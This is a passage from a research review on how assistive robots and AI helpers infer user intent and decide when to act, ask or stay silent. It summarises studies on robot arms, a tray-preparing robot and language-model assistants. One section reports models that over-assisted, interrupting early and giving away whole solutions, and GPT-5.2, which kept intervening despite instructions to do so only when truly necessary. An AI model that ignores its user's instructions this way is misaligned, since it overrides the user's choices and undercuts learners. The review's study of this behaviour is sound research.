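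One participant who did prefer the hindsight system changed how they steered. They let the robot do most of the moving and only corrected its aim. They gave no input along one of the three axes, because the robot was already moving that way. In *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Reddy (2022) saw a similar change in people flying a small drone. On their own, they steered at a steady rate throughout the flight. With a trained copilot program, they first turned the drone so that its camera faced the object they wanted to view, because only they knew which object that was, and then let the copilot fly to the landing pad.

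Changes like these make a robot's job easier, since the few commands that remain carry most of the information about the goal. But they also mean that a model of how people steer alone can't be relied on to fit people who have help. Reddy also found that people can steer badly for a consistent reason. Twelve people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. A program modeled them as making sensible choices based on a mistaken idea of how the craft moved, and their play was best explained by the idea that the game ran slower than it really did. When the program used this to work out where they were trying to go and took them there, they landed more often and crashed less.

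### Choosing a control mode that reveals more

In blending and hindsight optimization, the robot uses whatever evidence the person's steering happens to provide. But when the person steers with simple controls, the robot can influence how much their next command will reveal about what they want.

A person using a headrest with three switches can move a robot arm along only one dimension at a time. In the system that Gopinath and Argall tested, the left and right switches move the arm in opposite directions, and the back switch changes to the next of seven *control modes*. One mode might move the arm forward and back, and another left and right. Suppose two cups stand side by side, straight ahead of the arm. In the forward mode, the person will press the same switch whichever cup they want, so the robot can't tell which one it is. In the sideways mode, the switch they press will depend on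 the cup they want, so the robot can infer their choice.

*Active intent disambiguation* means putting the person in the mode where their next command will best separate the goals. The robot goes through each dimension of movement and simulates what it would come to believe if the person moved one way or the other. It then gives each result a score based on four features:

- the probability of the likeliest goal
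- the gap between the likeliest goal and the next
- the sum of the gaps between all pairs of goals
- how quickly the probabilities would spread apart if the movement continued

The robot multiplies the first three together, then averages that product with the fourth. It adds the scores for the dimensions in each mode and chooses the mode with the highest total.

With the two cups, a forward movement leaves the probabilities at 50% each, so both gaps are zero and so is the product. If a movement to the left would raise the left cup to 90%, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, and a movement to the right scores the same. The robot therefore chooses the sideways mode, so that the user's next move will indicate which cup they want. The programming helper did the same thing when it wrote the documentation line in `load_users` so that the programmer would have to choose an import next.

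Gopinath and Argall called this idea *inverse legibility* in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation* (2017), because it reverses the usual case in which a legible robot moves so that people can see where it is going. Here, the person's movement shows the robot their goal. The score is a heuristic that measures how far apart the goals' probabilities will be. Unlike the value of observing, it doesn't account for how much better the robot's help will be as a result, or whether the person has any use for a sideways movement at that point.

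Eight people tried the system with a six-axis robot arm, using both a joystick and the headrest. In one task they had to reach one of five objects, and in another they had to empty a cup into one of two containers and put it down in one of two places. They could always change modes themselves. On some trials, they could also press a button to have the robot choose the mode, and they had to do so at least once.

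With the headrest, people pressed significantly fewer buttons when they could ask for help. With the joystick, they changed modes by hand less often, but the presses needed to ask for help canceled out the reduction. Tasks took about as long either way. People failed 12 of 160 trials when they could ask and 2 of 96 when they couldn't. There were too few failures to show that asking caused them, but the higher failure rate doesn't count in its favor.

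It's also unclear whether better inference reduced the number of button presses. If the robot had identified goals much sooner, it would have taken more control, but its average share of the command was 0.27 with the option and 0.25 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot may simply have chosen modes that were useful for the task.

The effect may also have been small because people often asked the robot to choose a mode and then switched out of it at once, without giving a command, so the robot learned nothing. Gopinath and Argall suspect that they didn't understand how their commands would help the robot. The robot also took 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose a mode, which is a long time in a task that lasts 10 to 40 seconds. Participants overwhelmingly preferred having the option, but only four of the eight found it user-friendly. They mostly asked early in a trial, when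 the robot had the least information and its help could still save the most work. With the headrest, the requests were more spread out, probably because each switch press gave the robot so little information.

### Help on request, help when late, help at once

When a robot works beside a person instead of moving under their control, the question of when to start becomes sharper. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people prepare trays of food together with a two-armed robot called PR2. The person and the robot sat on opposite sides of a table and took objects from it to put on the tray. Some objects were in a zone that only the robot could use. Each person worked with the robot in three ways:

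- *On request:* the robot did one action each time the person said, "Robot, can you help me?"
- *Reactive:* the robot watched the person work and acted when the next step was overdue, which it took as a sign of difficulty.
- *Proactive:* the robot acted whenever there was something useful it could do without getting in the way of what the person was doing.

People liked the proactive robot best and worked most smoothly with it. They preferred the robot that waited for a request to the reactive one, even though they were idle for longer and finished more slowly when they had to ask for help. If they could decide when the robot acted, they tended to split the work about equally with it, and the split was similar with the proactive robot.

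The reactive robot leaves people alone until they need help, but they have to be late to get that help. Someone who has done their own part and is ready for the robot to fetch the last object can only wait until the robot's time limit runs out. With the other two robots, they could either ask for help or expect the robot to act without that wait.

This is good evidence for acting early, but only when the robot already knows what the person wants. Baraglia and colleagues gave the robot the finished layout of each tray, so it was unsure only which object the person would pick up next. Watching them could help it avoid a collision but couldn't reveal a different goal, so the main reason for waiting was missing. The experiment also slowed people down by making them record each step on a tablet, which gave the robot time to notice what had changed. A quicker person would have left less for a proactive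 robot to do.

### When letting go means yes

In all these systems, the robot estimates the person's goal, but the person can see that estimate only in how the arm moves. If a fork and a spoon lie close together, a movement toward one looks much like a movement toward the other, so the person may keep steering just to be safe.

*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) tests what people do when a robot displays the probability it assigns to each possible goal, such as 50% for one object, 35% for another and 15% for a third. Twenty-five people online watched a robot arm start moving toward one of three objects and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. Another ten steered a real arm with a gamepad. Both groups gave less input when they could see the probabilities, and the gamepad group strongly preferred seeing them. Hoegerman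 and colleagues conclude that people step in more readily when the display shows that the robot has the wrong goal, and let go more readily when it shows that the robot is right.

Showing the person the robot's guess about their goal changes what a missing command means. Suppose the robot displays an 80% probability that the person wants the fork and 20% that they want the spoon. The person can either push the hand 3 cm closer to what they want or do nothing. In the researchers' model, each centimeter of progress is worth 1 and each centimeter of pushing takes an effort of 1. When the person can see the display, the model multiplies that effort by the probability shown for the goal they want. Pushing therefore seems to take more effort when the robot is already going the right way, and less when it isn't.

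Without the display, pushing gains 3 and takes 3, so in this example people are as likely to push as not, whatever they want. If they do nothing, the probability that they want the fork stays at 80%. With the display, pushing has a net value of 3 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.6 for someone who wants the fork and 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.4 for someone who wants the spoon. Under the exponential formula with β = 1, someone who wants the fork does nothing 35% of the time, and someone who wants the spoon does nothing 8% of the time. If the person does nothing, the probability that they want the fork therefore rises from 80% to 94%.

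The robot in the study used a simpler formula that doesn't compare each command with the others the person could have given. With that formula, an input of zero doesn't change the probabilities. Letting go of the joystick affects arbitration instead, because α rises in small steps while the joystick is idle and falls in small steps while the person is using it.

Twelve people then used three versions of the robot for kitchen tasks, such as taking a can to a mug and putting it back. The first version used the hindsight method, as published in a longer form in 2018, without a display. The second added the display but interpreted commands as before. The third had the display and the new rules. On every task, people gave significantly fewer commands with the third version, and they rated it easier to control and better at predicting their goals. But the third version changed both the model of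 the person and the way α moved, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. A robot that takes more control whenever the joystick is idle will need fewer commands almost by design, as long as its guess is right.

Gopinath and Argall had treated silence in the opposite way. In their system, when commands stop, the probabilities drift back until every object is equally likely to be the goal. They reasoned that people with motor impairments stop for many reasons, including tiredness and the need to change modes, so a robot should let old evidence fade. In simulations with gaps in the input, their method identified the right goal 87.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the usual Bayesian method.

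Silence is good evidence of agreement only if the person is watching and could easily object, as with the programmer who could press Escape. Someone who has to press a headrest switch four times to reach the mode where they can object may do nothing because they're exhausted. Hoegerman and colleagues describe their work as help for people with motor impairments, but they recruited their in-person participants from a university community and don't report that any had such an impairment. Silence could be a much weaker sign of agreement among the people who need these arms than it was in the study.

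### When both sides wait

A *deadlock* occurs when the person and the robot each wait for the other to move. Suppose the person lets go of the joystick to see where the arm will go, and the robot is too unsure to help. Both parts of the blended command are then zero, so the arm stops and the robot gets no new evidence of what the person wants.

Gopinath and Argall's rules make the robot stop helping whenever the person waits long enough. With five objects, the estimated probability that the person wants the cup drifts back to 20% while the joystick is idle, and the robot gives no help below 24%. Stopping is sometimes useful. A person may let go because a child has reached across the table, and an arm that stops is then much safer than one that keeps raising its estimate for the cup. But a person who let go because they trusted the robot will see it slow down and stop for no obvious reason.

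Hindsight optimization postpones the deadlock, because even without input the arm moves to wherever the average remaining cost is lowest. In the example with two equally likely objects, it goes forward until it's halfway between them, then stops, because moving toward either object would help if the person wanted that one and hurt equally if they wanted the other. By then less of the task is left, and a single push to the left or right is enough to show which object the person wants.

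Hoegerman and colleagues raise α, the robot's share of control, during a silence, which gets the arm moving sooner. If α starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.01 every fiftieth of a second, it reaches a maximum of 0.8 after 1.2 seconds. But more control doesn't help the robot choose between objects, because their formula sends it toward the average of the objects' positions, weighted by probability. If two objects are 60 cm apart and the left one has a 60% probability of being the target, the robot heads for an empty spot 24 cm from the left one. The method therefore works best when one object is already fairly certain to be the target and the robot only needs permission to move.

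The reactive robot in the tray experiment used a time limit to guarantee that deadlocks would end, but people disliked it. The limit has to be long enough not to interrupt someone who is thinking, but a longer limit also delays help for someone who is stuck. (The calculation for such a limit is in "How to calculate whether waiting is worth it".) Letting people ask for help avoids the need to choose a limit, as long as they realize that the robot is waiting for them. A display of the robot's probabilities can make that clear, since a person who sees two objects at 50% each has a good reason to push toward one.

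Even with the right time limit, the robot has to know what to do when time runs out. The tray robot could do the next step because it knew what the finished tray should look like. A robot whose list of goals leaves out the user's goal, as in Du and colleagues' blocked grid, has to ask the user or return full control.

Current systems still have this problem. With the headset that Andrist and colleagues studied in 2026, the user and the system could each be waiting for the other to confirm that a step was finished. A time limit would have worked badly, since a user who is quiet for a while may be working slowly or may have finished. The headset might do better to show its own estimate, for example that the step looks finished. Users who agreed could move on without saying anything, and those still working would have a reason to say so.

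## How current language models choose between speaking, asking and staying silent

A chat assistant normally speaks only after the user sends a message. To study when a language model chooses to speak, researchers have to show it someone's work a little at a time and let it stay silent after each piece. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) did this with problem-solving. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a student reasoning step by step, and a stronger model played a teacher reading along. After every 50 characters, the teacher could either wait for the next 50 or send a message. It could send only one, and the student continued from that point with the advice.

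The test used 1,500 problems, split equally among code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. Four models each played the teacher, and they intervened in 90% of episodes, on average 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. On code debugging, GPT-5.2 intervened every time, almost always after the first 50 characters. When the researchers revealed the text 300 characters at a time, it intervened after the first 300, so it doesn't seem to have been reacting to anything specific the student wrote.

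Waiting had little downside in this game. The teacher kept its message if it read on, and the only drawback was that a wrong start would stay in the student's text. By the reasoning in "How to calculate whether waiting is worth it", a teacher should usually have read further.

In a second condition, the teacher models saw the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right before deciding whether and when to intervene. They intervened in 54% of episodes, on average 56% of the way through the attempt. When the student would have succeeded alone, they intervened less than 3% of the time. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B had interrupted 98% and 100% of those same successful attempts when they read along without knowing the outcome.

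On mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash intervened less often than the other models, in only 37% of episodes and in 13% of those where the student would have been right. Instructions made much less difference than the choice of model. Teo and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to intervene only if truly necessary, and it still intervened every time, after about 50 characters. Asking it to let the student reason independently didn't help either. They tested these instructions only with GPT-5.2 on code debugging, so other models may respond better.

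### Whether the early help was too much

When teachers who were reading along intervened, they corrected a wrong answer 25.5% of the time and made a right answer wrong 5.4% of the time, a net gain of about 20 right answers per 100 interventions. Teachers who knew the outcome had a net gain of 30 per 100 and made a right answer wrong only 1.2% of the time.

But the eager teachers intervened far more often, on 90% of problems against 54% for the informed ones. Multiplying the net gain per intervention by these rates gives about 18 extra right answers per 100 problems for the eager teachers (0.20 × 0.90) and 16 for the informed ones (0.30 × 0.54). The comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't locate the chosen moment for almost a quarter of the informed interventions and left those out. Still, speaking early wasn't a bad policy here if only the current answer matters.

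The objection to it is that the student may not learn much, because the teacher's messages often gave away so much that the student had little left to do. On code debugging, students gained more when they had to answer immediately after the message than when they could keep reasoning (24 per 100 against 17). Teo and colleagues then gave the student a new problem that needed the same skill, along with a record of the old problem and the teacher's help. Compared with having no record, this changed accuracy by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in code and +4 on brain teasers, but none of these differences was reliable.

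This is weak evidence about human learning. The simulated student can "learn" only by rereading the record, and it can't get bored, lose confidence or practice for a month. A record of the old problem that included no help made just as little difference, so the test may not be sensitive enough to detect useful teaching.

The experiment provides even less evidence about reading intent, because every student wanted the right answer and the teacher had a copy of it. The student's next line could show only whether they were on track, not what they wanted. A helper that can't yet tell whether `load_users` should read a file or a database has no answer to give away after 50 characters, so it might wait longer than these teachers did, or it might guess. The results do show that most of these models didn't gather more evidence when they could have done so with almost no downside.

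### How people used the same choice

Teo and colleagues also gave 50 people the same student reasoning on 30 of the brain teasers and had them act as teachers. Half read the reasoning as it unfolded, and half saw the whole attempt first.

| Teacher | Intervened | Average point in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People reading along | 74% | 74% of the way through |
| Models reading along | 94% | 24% |
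| People who saw the whole attempt | 79% | 63% |
| Models that saw the whole attempt | 71% | 57% |

When people could see the student's whole attempt, they stepped in slightly more often than the models did, so people weren't simply more reluctant to help. When they read along, they mostly waited until the student had done something they could respond to.

One puzzle changes the word BEETROOT into YOURSELF a letter at a time, and the solution is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 interrupted the student's first sentence, told the student to read the first and last words aloud, and spelled out what BEETROOT sounds like. A human teacher let the student finish a mistaken explanation about moving letters around, then suggested saying the phrase out loud. Among teachers who were reading along, models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, and people did so in 5.4% of theirs.

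People also intervened about 40% of the time on the six puzzles that the student would have solved alone, even when they knew the student would succeed. Models that had this information never said anything. Some people praised the student, and others pointed out a flawed step that hadn't affected the answer. Counting every unneeded message as too much help would therefore penalize some ordinary good teaching.

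### Noticing a mistake and speaking in time

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a setting where silence is an explicit option. A simulated person wearing smart glasses moves around a simulated building. After each action, the assistant receives new images from the glasses and can stay silent, give advice, correct a mistake or declare the task finished. Its instructions are to stay silent when speaking wouldn't help.

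Silence matters most in the 20 tasks the researchers call Prevention, in which the person follows a plan that is mostly right but contains at least one mistake. They might leave the fridge open while they fetch a phone, or put dough in the oven without scoring it. The assistant should keep quiet while the person is doing well and speak before the mistake does any harm. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on half of these tasks, and none of the other eleven models succeeded on more than 35%.

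The researchers then turned the same tasks into a quiz. They stopped the recording just before the assistant would have needed to speak and asked whether to stop the person and what was wrong.

| Model | Prevention tasks passed live | Right answers when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 30% | 75% |
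| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 65% |

When a quiz asked about the problem at the right moment, GPT-5.6 Sol identified it in 15 of 20 cases, but in the live task it prevented only three. The quiz is easier because the question hints that something may be wrong and one correct answer is enough. In the live task, the person also has to finish the job properly, and some tasks contain two mistakes. Each model took the quiz once, and a single task is worth five percentage points. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that a model's ability to judge a situation when asked is a poor guide to whether it will speak up unprompted.

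Wang and colleagues also measured timing in every kind of task that called for it. They checked whether the assistant's first relevant remark, regardless of its content, came after the earliest point at which it made sense and before a deadline. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 53%, and Fable 5.1 scored 44%. Both scored about 80% on giving clear instructions. Early and late remarks count the same in the timing score, so we can't tell from it whether the models talked too much or too little.

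Many failures began before the assistant decided whether to speak. In 70% to 86% of the failed tasks, depending on the model, the first serious error was misreading the scene or losing track of what had happened. An assistant that waits has to remember what it saw, because if it forgets the open fridge, it has no reason to mention it. When the assistants could keep written notes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Prevention rose from 15% to 30% and Fable 5.1's from 50% to 55%.

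The assistants sometimes found out more by asking the user to look around the room or turn a package over to show its label. Like Gopinath and Argall's choice of control mode for a robot arm, these requests make the user's next action more informative, but the action reveals facts about the room rather than what the user wants.

The simulated person usually starts by saying what they need, and in most tasks they follow instructions without getting tired of them. Three real people took over this role for 36 of the tasks. They each completed 15 or 16 with Fable 5.1 as the assistant, close to the simulated person's 13, but they were also carrying out set tasks. The benchmark therefore tests whether an assistant notices trouble and speaks in time. An assistant could do well on it and still misjudge what someone at home is trying to do.

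### Letting a pause call for help

A simpler way to time help is to let the user set how long the helper waits during a pause before stepping in. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a help button. In the study, 66 people solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars out of the way so that a red car can leave the board. A third had no help, a third could press a button for help, and a third set a timer before each puzzle. With the timer, the helper made a chosen number of moves if the player did nothing for the set time, such as ten seconds. Selecting or moving any car reset the clock. Players began each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents per helper move. The remaining money counted toward their bonus.

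The button users provide some evidence that a long pause can mean a user wants help. Their pause before asking for help was typically longer than about 92% of their other pauses in the same puzzle. These pauses averaged only 4.7 seconds, so a fixed limit of ten seconds would have kept many of these people waiting.

Players got about equally far in all three groups. The helper's moves were efficient but used up money, and the group with no help had significantly more left over than the timer group. People rated the timer's help 5.0 out of 7 for helpfulness and the button's 4.1, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people had used the help or how far they had got. Both may depend on whether someone had the timer or the button, so the adjustment could mislead. People seem not to have minded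 the timer and may have preferred it.

The players still responded better to the help than people did to the tray-preparing robot when it stepped in because someone was late. This may be because the players had chosen the delay themselves. One of them described the help as a gentle nudge when they were stuck. One player who had the button wanted the helper to offer a suggestion if they hadn't decided after a certain time.

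A single time limit won't suit everyone, though. Luo and colleagues asked the people who had no help how they would have liked to receive it. Ten of the twelve who planned their moves wanted to ask for it themselves. Of the nine who worked by trial and error, five wanted help after failed attempts. A planner who pauses is probably thinking, while someone who tries things quickly may be stuck without pausing. The helper in this study was an ordinary search program that knew the goal, so it never had to infer the player's intent from a pause.

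### Models that keep watching while they speak

Most language models can't use a pause as evidence, because they receive nothing until the user's turn is over. They also take in nothing new while producing a reply. Voice assistants usually add a separate, simpler program to detect the end of a sentence, but it has little basis for telling a finished thought from a pause to search for a word.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, describes a model that works without turns. It takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text, produces 200 milliseconds of output, which can be silence, and repeats. If the user says "put it in the" and then stops for two seconds, the model receives ten more pieces of input and can respond or stay silent after each. The input it receives during the pause becomes part of the record it uses to decide what to do next.

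Working this fast leaves the model little time for hard problems, so it passes them to a second model that runs in the background. The first model sends along the whole conversation, keeps listening, and brings in the results when they suit what the user is doing. According to *One Model Talks Another One Thinks*, OpenAI's GPT-Live has a similar design, in which one model listens and speaks at the same time and relies on a separate reasoning model.

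One test of the Thinking Machines model used recordings in which the user interrupts, murmurs agreement, talks to someone else or has other people speaking in the background. In several of these situations, staying silent is often the right response. The model scored 77.8, and the best commercial system in the comparison scored 54.3. Thinking Machines Lab also asked models to count exercise repetitions in a video, or to say "start" and "stop" when a person began and finished an action. The commercial systems it tested either stayed silent or gave wrong answers, because they waited for a spoken cue that never came.

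In these video tests, the user has said in advance what the model should react to, so the model has to notice the moment but doesn't have to judge whether speaking is worthwhile. A programmer who says "tell me when I've written a bug" has already made that judgment. Without such an instruction, the model would have to weigh the benefit of a remark against the interruption five times a second, or 300 times a minute. If it wrongly spoke one time in a hundred, it would interrupt three times a minute, and at one in a thousand, about once every three minutes. A helper with continuous input has much better evidence than a model that speaks only when the user has finished, but it also has to be far more reliable at staying silent.

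Continuous sound and video quickly fill the model's context, the record it can take into account, which still limits how long a helper can usefully watch. For example, the helper may lose a remark from two hours ago that explains what a programmer is doing now.

### When asking is the better choice

When someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast and then waits for it, they do nothing more to show what they want, so the assistant can only guess or ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this case. The team includes Pattie Maes, who defended software agents in the 1997 debates.

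They judge a question by how much the user's answer would help the assistant, just as the value of observing measures how much it would help to wait and see the user's next action. For a picture of breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more.

The difficulty is that an assistant doesn't know beforehand which missing detail matters. The researchers therefore created cases in which the training program knows what is missing:

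1. Take a very detailed description of an image and split it into separate details, each with a weight for its importance and a yes-or-no check.
2. Hide some of the details and rewrite the rest as a short, natural request.
3. Let the assistant question a simulated user who has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. Have the assistant write its own description, and reward it for the hidden details it recovered.

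The reward is the share of the missing information that ends up in the result:

```
recovered share = total weight of the hidden details recovered
                  divided by the total weight of all hidden details
```

In an invented example, the hidden details are an oak table (weight 0.9), pancakes (0.4) and striped curtains (0.2). An assistant with time for only one question recovers 60% of the missing weight if it asks about the table, but 27% if it asks about the food. The simulated users varied in patience, and the assistant couldn't know when one would stop answering, so it had a reason to ask the most useful questions first.

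The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. It helped people match a reference image significantly better than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that the choice of questions matters and that a model can learn to choose better ones from simulated users. If a helper asks poor questions, asking may seem less useful than it is.

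The participants had an unusual advantage because the image they wanted was in front of them, so they could answer a question about the table by looking. Someone with only a rough idea of a picture would have to invent the answer.

### A budget for questions

An assistant that works with the same person for days can reuse the answers it gets. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated household robot. Every hour from nine in the morning, the robot watches the person do the first of several related tasks and has to work out how to help with the rest. It can ask about the person's overall intent, ask about the specific task, or ask nothing. Each question uses part of a limited budget, and once that runs out, the robot has to act on its best guess. It stores the answers and the results for later days.

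A question that isn't worth asking for a single use can be worth asking if the answer will be reused. In the scoring used earlier for `load_users`, a true answer raises the result from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 0.8. If questioning someone who is rushing through breakfast subtracts 2, the question isn't worth asking for one morning. But if the answer holds for three mornings, the total gain is 2.4, which exceeds the 2 subtracted. This favors asking early, when the robot has little history with the user and can use the answer for the longest time.

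To judge the balance between help and questions, He and colleagues define *clarification utility*:

```
clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)
```

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. If it asks a question at every second step and its accuracy rises to 80%, it scores 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53, so asking lowered its score. If it asks once at every step and is then always right, it scores 1 / 2 = 0.50.

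The formula implicitly penalizes questions, because an extra question raises the score only if it adds more correct actions, on average, than the current score. A robot scoring 0.60 must gain more than six correct actions from every ten extra questions to improve its score, while a robot scoring 0.20 must gain more than two. The penalty therefore grows with the robot's score, but a question to someone carrying a hot pan counts the same as one to someone sitting down. The measure is useful for comparing robots on the same tasks, but it doesn't supply the validated figure that An found missing for how much an interruption burdens a person.

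In tests with ten simulated people in five homes, robots that could ask questions gave more accurate help and had higher clarification utility than robots that only inferred and acted. They also generally inferred the person's intent more steadily, especially when the person or the home changed from day to day. This is probably because old observations are less useful with a new person and a question works immediately.

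### When the user hasn't decided yet

A helper can discover a user's intent by asking or watching only if the user has one. Suppose a programmer has typed `def load_users(source):` but hasn't decided where the users should be stored. The next line can't reveal a choice they haven't made. They might write a line of documentation or stop typing, so a helper waiting for evidence may wait a long time. If the helper asks, the programmer may only say "I'm not sure".

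A third approach is to show the options. In the same scoring, a question that the programmer can't answer still subtracts 0.4 and leaves the helper with its best guess. Let s be the probability that they can't answer. Suppose also that showing short versions of both functions subtracts 0.5, because there is more to read, and that the programmer can recognize the better one on sight:

```
value of asking       = (1 − s) × 1 + s × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.6 − 0.8s
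value of showing both = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
```

Showing both versions is better than asking if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the programmer hasn't made up their mind. Below that, asking is better. The figures are invented, and showing both versions loses its advantage if the programmer would eventually want neither.

DiscoverLLM, from February 2026, addresses users who have not yet formed an intent. The clarification training above can't prepare a model for these users, because its simulated user always has a complete description to consult. Chan and colleagues' trained helper also showed options first, but the options can shape what the person ends up wanting, as in the writing experiments. Showing two contrasting versions is probably safer than showing one, though the helper still chooses which two to show.

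Even an undecided user usually has some settled intentions. A writer may have no idea how an essay will end but still know that they want to finish the current paragraph. In a one-week Google DeepMind study of a writing partner that made unprompted suggestions, good timing depended on respecting the writer's current intentions. A writer might welcome three possible endings when they stop to plan, but find them a nuisance in the middle of a sentence. Their next action can show whether they are ready to think about the ending, though it doesn't reveal what the ending will be.
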